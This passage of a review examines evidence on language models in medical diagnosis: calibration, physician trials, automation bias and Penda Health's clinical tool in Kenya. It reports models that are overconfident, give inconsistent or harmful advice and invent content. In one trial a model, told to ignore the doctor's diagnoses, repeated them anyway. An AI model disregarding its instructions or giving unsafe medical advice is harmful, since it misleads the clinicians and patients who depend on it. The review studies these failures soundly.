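A model could avoid some of these errors by abstaining, which means handing a case to a person when it is unsure. Abstention only works if the model tends to be less confident in the cases it would get wrong. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model says it is 80% sure in each of 30 cases and is right in 24 of them, it is well calibrated on those cases. If it is right in only 15, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

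Suppose a well-calibrated model diagnoses 100 patients. It is 96% sure in 50 cases and gets 48 right, 80% sure in 30 and gets 24 right, and 40% sure in 20 and gets 8 right. A clinic can choose how confident the model must be before it answers:

| Cases the model answers | Share answered (coverage) | Accuracy on those cases | Wrong answers | Cases left for a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 80% | 20 | 0 |
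| At least 80% sure | 80% | 90% | 8 | 20 |
| At least 96% sure | 50% | 96% | 2 | 50 |

The strictest rule removes nine tenths of the wrong answers, but doctors then have to see half the patients. A model that was 96% sure about all 100 patients would make the same 20 errors, and neither rule would stop any of them. If it instead said it was 80% sure every time, it would be perfectly calibrated, since it is right in 80 of the 100 cases, but its confidence still would not help anyone decide which patients need a doctor.

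A model's confidence seems to be somewhat informative in practice. In a telemedicine study that Sivanathan and colleagues describe, a model agreed with clinicians in 96.3% of cases above its confidence threshold and 87.0% of those below it.

Other studies found that models handle uncertainty badly. A script concordance test presents a suspected diagnosis and one new finding, and asks whether the finding makes the diagnosis more likely, less likely or neither. Answers are compared with those of a panel of experienced doctors. If a doctor suspects giant cell arteritis, a tender temple should raise the probability and a new pair of reading glasses should not change it. McCoy and colleagues gave models such questions in a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*. According to Sivanathan and colleagues, leading models did worse than senior physicians, were consistently overconfident, and rarely answered that a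 finding changed nothing. A model with this habit could arrive at a diagnosis by treating a series of irrelevant details as evidence. The test measures how models revise a judgement, which is related to calibration but distinct from it.

Kumaran and colleagues (2026) found that models tend to keep an answer once they have given it, but change it too readily when someone challenges it. A model's stated confidence may therefore depend on how the conversation went as well as on the medical evidence.

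A model's confidence in the most likely disease can mislead even when it is well calibrated. A model might give a 74-year-old woman a 90% probability of tension headache and be right about nine in ten such patients. If the tenth has giant cell arteritis and goes home untreated, she could lose her sight. Sivanathan and colleagues therefore argue that triage should depend on how confidently the model can exclude the dangerous alternatives, not on its confidence in the most likely diagnosis.

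### Will better models fix this?

Sivanathan and colleagues propose that any test of autonomous triage should deliberately withhold information, so that researchers can see whether a model looks for it. They want the scoring to penalise missed emergencies more than needless referrals, but still to penalise both, because otherwise a model could earn a perfect safety score by sending everyone to hospital. Cortico Health already plots each model's missed dangerous diagnoses against its unnecessary escalations.

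Finally, they want evidence that simulated patients resemble real ones. Clinicians should be unable to tell simulated transcripts from real ones, rare emergencies should occur about as often as in life, and scores should predict results with real patients. The headache study does well on their first demand, since it removed information in controlled steps. It would fail on the frequency of emergencies, because Auger and Scott made all 33 diagnoses equally common. That was a sensible way to collect enough rare cases, but a triage developer would need a second test with a realistic case mix.

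The argument's most disputable claim is that larger models alone will not solve the problem. Sivanathan and colleagues argue that models are trained first to produce probable continuations of text and then to please users, and that neither stage penalises a missed haemorrhage more than an unnecessary scan. Eight of the 13 researchers are affiliated with the company Atman Labs, though the paper declares no conflict of interest.

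This reasoning isn't enough to predict what a trained model will do. Medical texts often show doctors asking whether a headache came on suddenly, so a model that learns to continue such texts could learn to ask too. Developers can also penalize dangerous errors more heavily during training.

Newer models seem better at gathering and using information. In OncoRounds, more recent models tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.51), as did larger ones among the 15 whose size is public (0.45). Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its wrong or partly right first diagnoses by the last round, while Qwen3 Next 80B, a smaller model, corrected one of 14. In KlinikeBench, Claude Opus 5 asked roughly 90% of the required questions but often failed to complete the required actions. In the study by Rao and colleagues, models trained to reason at length averaged 76% on a score that rewards balanced performance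 across five clinical tasks, compared with 67% for other models.

NOHARM gives more support to the sceptics. Scores on it have risen only modestly, while scores on MedQA have approached the maximum. Results on general benchmarks explained a median of 53% of the variation in severe error rates across all the models, but they explained only 9% among the better half. Part of that drop is statistical, because correlations shrink when researchers compare only models with similar scores. Still, a hospital choosing between two leading models would learn very little about their safety from their exam results.

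Structured questioning may help as much as a better model. Sivanathan and colleagues cite SymptomAI (Breda and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 13,917 people to different kinds of conversation. Systems that interviewed people systematically before suggesting a diagnosis did better than ones that let the user lead, and their differential diagnoses were more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations. This partly supports the claim about scale, since the improvement came from a procedure and not a larger model. But it also suggests the weakness is fairly easy to reduce, which fits poorly with the idea that it is fundamental to how models learn.

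Telling a model to ask more questions is not enough. In an earlier experiment, MediQ (2024), prompting models to gather more history lowered their accuracy by as much as 11.3%. Choosing questions is hard, and even a system that always picks the single most informative one can choose badly. Suppose two medicines are harmless alone but dangerous together. Asking about only one of them reveals little, so such a system might ask about neither and miss the cause of the patient's symptoms. SymptomAI dealt mainly with everyday illnesses, where failing to ask such a question seldom does serious harm, so its success doesn't yet show that structured interviews catch emergencies.

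## Randomised experiments on people who use a model's advice

When a model misses an emergency, a doctor who checks its advice can prevent harm to the patient, but only if they notice the mistake. The doctor can also make things worse by rejecting correct advice. Tests of a model alone don't measure how often either happens, because nobody has to read the model's answer and decide what to do with it.

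Randomised trials can measure the net effect of a model's advice on physicians' diagnoses. Researchers randomly assign physicians to diagnose the same cases either with a model or with their usual resources. If physicians chose for themselves, those who chose the model might also be younger or better trained, and researchers couldn't tell whether the model or these differences had raised their scores. Random assignment spreads such differences roughly evenly between the groups, so a gap in scores too large to be due to chance must come from access to the model. The size of the gap also depends on how physicians use the model, including what they type, how much of the reply they read and whether they believe it.

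### What physicians gain from a model

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. All of them could use ordinary references such as UpToDate and Google, and half could also use GPT-4. Nobody had published the cases, so the model could not have learned the answers in training. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Graders who did not know which physicians could use GPT-4 scored the whole answer.

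The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one is possible. When the researchers themselves gave GPT-4 the same cases, its median score was 92%, which they had not expected.

The physicians in the GPT-4 group therefore had a source of better answers but gained little from it. One reason may be that the researchers had refined their instructions to the model beforehand, while the physicians wrote their own. Inexperience may also have mattered, since nine of the 25 physicians had used such a model at most once. The 92% is also a rough figure, since it comes from three attempts at each of six cases.

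Goh and colleagues' second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), gave 92 physicians five patient-management cases, with the information in each revealed in stages. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% and those without it 35.7%, and this time the difference was too large to attribute to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. Physicians who used it took about two minutes longer per case and wrote longer answers. Adjusting for answer length reduced their advantage from 6.5 points to 3.7.

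Physicians lost no marks for wrong answers in that trial, so they could raise their scores by adding suggestions. The researchers therefore rated separately how much harm each response might do. They judged that 7.7% of responses written with GPT-4 and 7.5% of those written without it could cause severe harm. The model seems to have helped physicians include more of what the patient needed, but there is no sign that it made severely harmful plans rarer.

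Physicians who know how to use a model might gain more. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial in Pakistan that ended in May 2025, all the physicians first had training in AI. Those with access to a model then scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without. This gain is far larger than in either American trial, but we can't attribute all of it to the training, because the trial had no untrained group. The physicians without the model also scored well below Goh's control group, which left more room for improvement. The model alone still scored 11.5 points higher than the trained physicians who used it.

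Google researchers found a similar result with an older model. *Nature Medicine*'s *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists a 2025 study by McDuff and colleagues in which 20 physicians worked on 302 cases from the *New England Journal*'s hospital conferences. Their ten suggestions included the right disease in 44.4% of cases without the model and 51.7% with it. The model alone reached 59.1%.

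### Faster but no more accurate

MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes the ALLIANCE trial, in which Johannes Knitza and colleagues tested Prof. Valmed, a language model built for doctors. Since March 2025, the model has carried the mark that allows its sale in the European Union as a medical product. The researchers gave 82 physicians in Germany and Norway three difficult cases from published reports. In one, a 61-year-old man with Cogan syndrome, a rare inflammation of the eyes and inner ears, had ringing in his ears, worsening hearing, joint pain, blurred vision and red eyes.

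Physicians who used the software ranked the right disease first in 33.3% of cases, compared with 35.0% for those who used their ordinary resources. The software did save time, taking 94 seconds per case compared with 206 for ordinary resources.

The trial also shows why a control group matters. Physicians first answered without help, then with either the software or ordinary references. Accuracy rose from 22% to 33% in the software group, and Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports a rise from 23.3% to 35.0% in the group using ordinary references. Without that second group, researchers would have credited the software with a gain that a search engine could provide.

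Prof. Valmed on its own also got 33.3%, so the physicians had little to learn from it on these cases. There were only three cases, and a different three might have made the product look better. Physicians using the software included the right disease among their three suggestions in 49.2% of cases, compared with 39.2% in the control group, but chance could explain that difference.

The physicians' confidence is a bigger worry than their accuracy, because a doctor who feels surer is less likely to order another test or ask a colleague. Before using the software, physicians in the software group were 39% confident on average and right 22% of the time. Afterwards they were 57% confident and right 33% of the time, so their overconfidence grew from 17 percentage points to 24. The control group showed the same pattern, so the software wasn't the only cause.

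The table sets the five trials side by side.

| Trial | Physicians without the model | Physicians with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, GPT-4 (2024) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management, GPT-4 (2025) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Journal cases, top-10, Google's model (2025) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Diagnosis, trained physicians in Pakistan (2025) | 42.6% | 71.4% | About 83% |
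| Rheumatology, top-1, Prof. Valmed (2026) | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Pooled results suggest a small average benefit. In *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues (2025) combined 15 studies with 498 physicians and found an effect of 0.20, measured as Hedges' *g* (the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of individual scores). An updated version covered 42 studies up to June 2026 and found an effect of 0.22, according to Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026). Goh and colleagues expected scores to have a standard deviation of about 16 points when they planned their first trial. With that spread, an effect of 0.22 would raise the average score by three to four points.

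Results varied widely between models and medical fields, and most of the studies used simulated cases. The average barely changed between the two versions, although the number of studies nearly tripled and models improved a great deal in that time. This may be partly because many of the newer studies still used older models, but it also fits the pattern in the table, where physicians often don't use the better advice that a better model could give them.

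### When the advice is wrong

Researchers can measure how well physicians resist bad advice by planting errors in it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial from the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included training in evaluating a model's output critically. They could choose to consult GPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

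Physicians who received sound advice on all six cases scored 84.9%, and those who received flawed advice on three of them scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. If the groups did equally well on the three cases where both received sound advice, the 14-point difference came entirely from the other three, where it would have been about 28 points.

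The researchers attribute the fall to automation bias, but it could have two causes. The errors may have misled the physicians, or the physicians may simply have missed out on the help that the other group received. Only a third group with no advice would show whether bad advice was worse than none. The trial also had no untrained physicians, so although it shows that 20 hours of training did not make people immune, it cannot show how much the training protected them.

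*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) recorded each physician's answers before and after they saw a model's advice. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each question, they saw the answer from CORA, an assistant built on a language model that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. They judged whether the cited passages supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own. This was not a randomised comparison, because all the physicians answered first without the advice and then with it.

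Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

The same counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and that the physician still reached the right answer in only about a third of those. In 48 of the 92, the physician had started with the right answer, and kept it 31 times. In the other 44, the physician had also started with a wrong answer, and none ended up with the right one.

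The physicians also rejected good advice. CORA was right 171 times when the physician was wrong, and in 61 of those the physician kept the wrong answer. Always following CORA would have given the right answer in about 87.5% of decisions, a higher rate than the physicians achieved with its help, although they did not know in advance which of its answers were right.

Citations made the physicians more willing to follow CORA whether it was right or wrong. When CORA was wrong and a physician had the right answer, the physician kept it in 23 of 25 cases where no citation seemed to them to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one did. The samples are small, and physicians who already half believed the wrong answer may have read the citations more generously, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Source links are supposed to let doctors verify an answer, but here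 doctors often gave up a correct answer when a citation seemed to support the wrong one.

Clinicians also accept bad advice outside experiments. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a study of Kenyan clinics in which clinicians fully or partly followed a model's harmful recommendations in 59% of cases.

### Why a second look often fails

Psychologists studied automation bias in aviation, the military and medicine long before language models existed. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which attributes the bias to how people divide their attention. People can't watch everything closely, so they spend less effort on a task that a machine seems to handle well. A doctor who has seen a model give forty correct answers has some reason to read the next one quickly. Language models may make this worse, because they explain wrong answers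 as fluently as correct ones.

Anchoring is a different mechanism, in which people start from the first answer they consider and adjust too little for later evidence. If the 74-year-old woman's doctor reads "tension headache" in a model's summary before meeting her, the doctor might attribute her aching jaw to her teeth and never examine the artery at her temple. This could happen even to a doctor who distrusts the model, because reading its answer first may be enough to anchor their judgement.

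*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested how time pressure, which leaves less attention for checking, affects experts' use of an AI's advice. The experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), wrong advice moved an expert from the right side of a 25% threshold to the wrong side. Time pressure did not make this more common, but when it did happen, the experts' estimates were further from the truth under time pressure.

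That 7% understates how persuasive the wrong advice was, because it is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right. A second pathology study, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), reports a randomised trial in which accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 0.6% of 5,264 observations. But the AI's prediction was wrong just 120 times, and the researchers counted 12 clear cases in which a pathologist adopted an error, or one for every ten wrong predictions. The 0.6% is low mainly because the AI was usually right, so a hospital whose model makes more mistakes would need the one-in-ten figure.

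*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy. Adding visual explanations did not remove the effect, though explanations might be expected to help people spot bad advice. That study and the two in pathology used AI that analyses images, so their numbers may not apply to language models, although the weaknesses in human attention are presumably the same.

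### Whether the model or the doctor should go first

If anchoring is the problem, one remedy is to have doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the model's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested this with 70 American physicians, using the same cases and scoring as Goh's first trial. One group read GPT-4's analysis before giving their own answers. The other group answered first, pasted their answers into the system and then read GPT-4's analysis. The system could also produce a table showing where the two analyses agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis.

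Physicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the group that saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16). Making doctors commit to an answer before seeing the model's opinion did not raise their scores in this trial and may have lowered them.

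One explanation is that the model anchored on the doctors' diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time if it had seen them, but only 3% of the time if it had not. It was instructed to ignore the doctor's answer but evidently didn't always do so. When the model repeats the doctor's diagnoses, its second opinion adds little. A system could avoid this by having the model analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer, and showing the model's opinion only after the doctor has committed to an answer. Everett and colleagues did not test that arrangement.

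Both groups scored higher than the 75% that physicians scored without AI. That 75% comes from the first answers of the group that consulted the model second, so the group's rise to 82% may include some benefit from returning to the case, as happened with ordinary references in the ALLIANCE trial. Comparing the 75% with the other group's 85% is fairer because it compares two randomly assigned groups. The model also made some answers worse. In the group that saw it second, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

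Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for these gains, since plain access to GPT-4 had added only two points on the same cases. They may be right, but their physicians also had more experience with such tools than Goh's. Both groups could see the table of disagreements, so the trial can't show how much it helped. The model failed to produce the table in 10% of the cases where the physician went first.

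Physicians did catch some errors. The model's response to one participant described a patient as having a fever, although the case gave a temperature of 99.6°F (37.6°C). The participant objected, and the model's reply accepted the correction. An error like this is easier to catch than an omission, because the case contains the fact that contradicts it.

In another form of oversight, the model talks to the patient while a physician supervises. In a study by Sivanathan and colleagues, AMIE, Google's conversational system, took histories from 100 urgent-care patients before their appointments. A physician watched every conversation and could stop it. The clinic's staff had already sent emergencies elsewhere, so the study cannot show whether a supervisor would notice if the model missed an emergency.

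Watching every conversation also takes much of the time the model might save. In a version called guardrailed AMIE, a physician instead reviews the consultation afterwards. This should be quicker, but the reviewer has only the answers to the questions the model asked. Contacting the patient to fill a gap causes a delay that could matter in an emergency.

### When the user is not a doctor

Patients who consult a chatbot at home have to check its advice themselves. The best evidence on how well this works comes from a trial mentioned earlier, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Bean, Payne and colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group relied on internet searches or their own knowledge.

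Each participant received one or two of ten scenarios written by doctors. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind.

Models that received the full scenarios named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people who used them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The gap was smaller for the course of action, which the models got right in 56.3% of cases and their users in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well as the models' users on the course of action, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which works out at roughly 45% of cases.

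Much of the loss happened within the conversation. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left things out. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information. The user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

The rest was lost when users wrote down their answers, because they left out the relevant condition in about half the cases where the model had mentioned it. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions users listed, 38.7% were correct, so users were barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

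The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care. A user who sees only one of these replies cannot tell whether it is correct.

Neither exam questions nor simulated patients would have revealed the problem. The models' accuracy on exam questions about the same conditions was largely unrelated to how well their users did. When Bean and colleagues replaced the human participants with language models, scores rose and only weakly matched the results with people. This is a reason for caution about the many tests that rely on simulated patients, including the headache conversations that Auger and Scott used.

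The participants were role-playing, and people in real pain might describe it more fully or less clearly. The three models also date from 2024 or earlier. SymptomAI's structured interviews suggest that better questioning could recover much of what users leave out at first. That would be less helpful to users who can't tell a good suggestion from a bad one, unless the model also offers fewer suggestions and gives clear instructions on what to do next.

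### Loss of skill after long use

Doctors can often catch a model's error only because they could have made the diagnosis without it. If regular use weakens that ability, their checking might work in the first month but fail after several years. The trials of physicians with language models can't show whether this happens, because a typical session lasted about an hour.

The clearest evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. The review *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* describes a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues that compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after clinics introduced it. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before and 22.1% after, a drop of about one in every 16 examinations. The study was not randomised, so a change in the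 patients or in the doctors' workload over the same period could explain part of the fall.

Learning with AI may have a different effect from switching to it later. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with computer-aided detection later did better when working independently than doctors who had trained conventionally. But the study used past records of only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could have produced the result. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* describes the evidence on both learning and loss of skill as scarce.

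All of these studies involved AI that analyses images. Finding a growth on a screen takes constant visual attention, whereas diagnosing a headache depends more on knowing what to ask. Doctors who leave the questions to a language model might lose that skill too, but no comparable study seems to have measured how well they diagnose unaided after months or years of using one.

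## Studies of models at work in clinics

In the randomised experiments on model advice, nobody's health depended on the answers. To learn whether a model helps patients, researchers have to use it in a working clinic and track the health of the people treated there. Few have done so. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies up to late 2025, of which only 19 were prospective randomised trials with real-world data. Even fewer may have tracked patients' health, since some such trials might measure only the quality of the notes.

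### A tool that checks the notes during a visit

Much of the best evidence comes from Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, who study for three years, work for a year as supervised interns, and then diagnose and prescribe on their own. An officer may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to ask.

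Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends clinicians' notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o to check. In the first version, introduced in February 2024, the clinician had to click a button to get feedback. The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs automatically. Whenever the clinician fills in one of the main parts of the record (the complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves on, the software sends the model everything recorded so far, along with a summary of local guidelines. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds. Green means no concern. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, although they can then leave the plan unchanged.

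Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how hard it was to decide when to interrupt clinicians. At first Penda tried checking the notes only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the next steps to the patient and felt awkward about changing them. Early tests also produced too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history, so the team relaxed the rule for those gaps but kept red alerts for missing vital signs, such as heart rate.

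Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a 4-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought he had a cold until she saw a yellow alert to check his heart because his heart rate was fast. She listened and heard a whoosh, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. The model could raise the alert because somebody had already measured and recorded the boy's heart rate. Njeri says the advice is helpful about half the time and seldom wrong.

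### Harmful advice from the first version

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined the version with the button. Between July and September 2024, clinicians used it in 46.8% of consultations. Physicians reviewed 1,469 of these, comparing the notes written before the advice, the advice and the final notes.

The physicians judged that 99% of the model's responses fitted local guidelines, but 115 responses (7.8%) contained a recommendation that could harm the patient, most often an unsuitable medicine. They rated 37 of these as major safety concerns and 78 as minor. They also found invented or inaccurate content in 3.4% of responses. In one, the model expanded "FGC", the clinician's abbreviation for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision".

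Clinicians appeared to follow the harmful advice fully in 25 of the 115 cases and partly in 42, a total of 58%. (Sivanathan and colleagues give 59%, apparently because they added two rounded percentages.) Automation bias may have contributed, but in 62% of all the consultations the clinicians changed nothing in response to the model.

The clinicians seem to have missed more good advice than bad. The reviewers found a safety concern in the clinician's first notes in 547 consultations, and the model almost always addressed the problems in those notes. Yet it reduced the risk in only 118 consultations, and it potentially increased the risk in 67. That is a net gain only if the prevented harms were at least roughly as serious as the added ones.

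Follow-up reviews found that none of the harmful advice had led to a bad outcome for a patient. This is only weakly reassuring, because a harm that affected one patient in 50 would have about a one-in-four chance of not appearing among 67 patients. Clinicians chose when to click the button, and the study had no control group, so it can't show whether visits with the tool were safer than visits without it.

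### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom and colleagues studied the second version between January and April 2025. At each of 15 clinics, Penda randomly gave half the clinicians access to the tool. For the others, the tool logged alerts that nobody at the clinic could see. The comparison covered 106 clinicians and nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, who had not heard of the tool, then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

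The table gives results for the main period, which began in March. Korom and colleagues report the relative reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error. The approximate error rates can be calculated from those figures.

| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
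| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

Penda's clinicians would have to use the tool in about 18 visits to prevent one diagnostic error. Even with the tool, the panel found a diagnostic error in more than a quarter of visits.

UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* praises the study but warns that unusually high initial error rates and a non-standard measure of diagnostic errors may have inflated the reductions. The high initial rate mainly limits what other clinics can expect, since a clinic with fewer errors has fewer to prevent. The measure is a more serious problem because the raters saw only the notes, and when two rated the same visit, their agreement on whether the diagnosis was an error was not far above chance (a kappa of 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

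Random disagreement of this kind would make a real difference harder to detect, but it would not create a false one. A shared preference for fuller notes could, because by the end of the study the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. When GPT-4.1 rated the visits instead, the reduction in treatment errors grew from 13% to 21.5%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the larger reduction may have arisen because another language model had already been checking the notes as clinicians wrote them.

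The tool also had much less effect in its first month, when clinicians using it made 6% fewer diagnostic errors than those without it, a difference that could have been due to chance. Clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about as often as colleagues who could not see the alerts. Penda then fixed slow responses, assigned a coach at each clinic, showed clinicians how they ranked against their peers, and taught them to write notes during the visit. Unresolved alerts fell to 20% of visits. The control group did not get the coaching on alerts, so the results in the table show the combined effect of the tool and the coaching.

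Over the same weeks, the share of visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and hardly changed among the others. The clinicians with the tool may have been learning to avoid mistakes, which would be the opposite of the loss of skill feared in colonoscopy. They may also have been learning to write notes that the tool would not mark red. The extra care lengthened visits to a median of 16.4 minutes, compared with 13.0 without the tool.

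When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of the tool group and 4.3% of the others said they had not improved. This difference could easily be chance, and about 60% of patients did not respond. Patients' reports are also a doubtful measure of good care. Patients who had received an unsuitable medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only suitable ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

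Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and two concerned deaths. A young adult with chest pain died in the control group. The model had produced several red alerts, but the clinician could not see them. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died in the tool group during the first month. The model had advised giving oxygen, but red alerts did not yet display reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. The model's advice did not cause the harm in any of the 12 reports. But staff report only the problems they notice, so the reports would not include a misdiagnosis that nobody discovered. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

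### A randomised trial that followed patients

A team led by researchers in Kenya then tested the second version in a trial whose main outcome was patients' health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports the results. The team randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and analysed data from 9,347 of their patients, seen between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and advice but had no part in the design or analysis.

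The trial counted a treatment failure if, within 14 days, a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants called patients on days 3 and 14. Kenyan family physicians then judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the tool group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. However, the main analysis, which accounts for differences between clinics and between clinicians, estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher).

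The reversal probably arose because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, treated 1,088 patients in the tool group and only 401 in the control group. If patients at such clinics tended to do worse whoever saw them, the raw counts would make the tool look worse than it was. The 23% decrease in treatment failures that Michigan Public reports is this adjusted estimate, not a fall in the number of failures. Because the interval includes the possibility of no effect, the trial did not show that the tool helped patients.

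The study did not show that the tool was useless either. Agweyu and colleagues had planned it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from a tool whose advice clinicians may ignore. The interval makes an effect that large unlikely but does not rule out a smaller one. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

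Serious harms were rarer still. In the tool group, 14 patients died or were admitted to hospital, compared with 17 in the control group. Reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool, but Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers are far too small to show that it is safe. The trial also excluded anyone who needed emergency treatment on arrival, which probably removed some patients with must-not-miss diagnoses.

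The notes improved, as they had in the earlier study. In the 2,000 notes that reviewers read, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool. Decisions that the researchers could check against clear rules did not visibly improve. Clinicians handled antibiotics correctly for 42% of feverish patients with the tool and 46% without it. They newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults assessed with the tool and 5.5% of those assessed without it. Some of these groups were small, so the researchers could have missed a modest benefit. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, while the model cost 4 cents.

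Clinicians may have benefited less from the tool than they could have. The reviewers rated 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%. The reviewers thought most decisions about how far to follow the advice were unjustified. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so its results are a better guide than those of the coached rollout to what would happen if a clinic simply switched the tool on.

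Penda's clinics are private and urban, and the company already audits its clinicians' work. The tool might help more where care is worse, or less where records are poor. Kuria, Kamau and colleagues (2026) have begun testing a different tool at two public facilities in Kenya, but their study, *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols*, is an early-stage evaluation.

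### When someone else examines the same patient

The trial may have found better notes but unchanged outcomes because the effect on patients was too small to detect, or because the notes improved more than the care did. A study in Kano, Nigeria, by Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, helps to separate these two explanations.

At two clinics, a community health worker interviewed each patient and wrote a plan, then received a language model's comments and could revise the plan. A physician independently examined and treated the same patient, so the model's advice never affected anyone's care. Afterwards the physician rated the health worker's original and revised plans without knowing which was which. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms.

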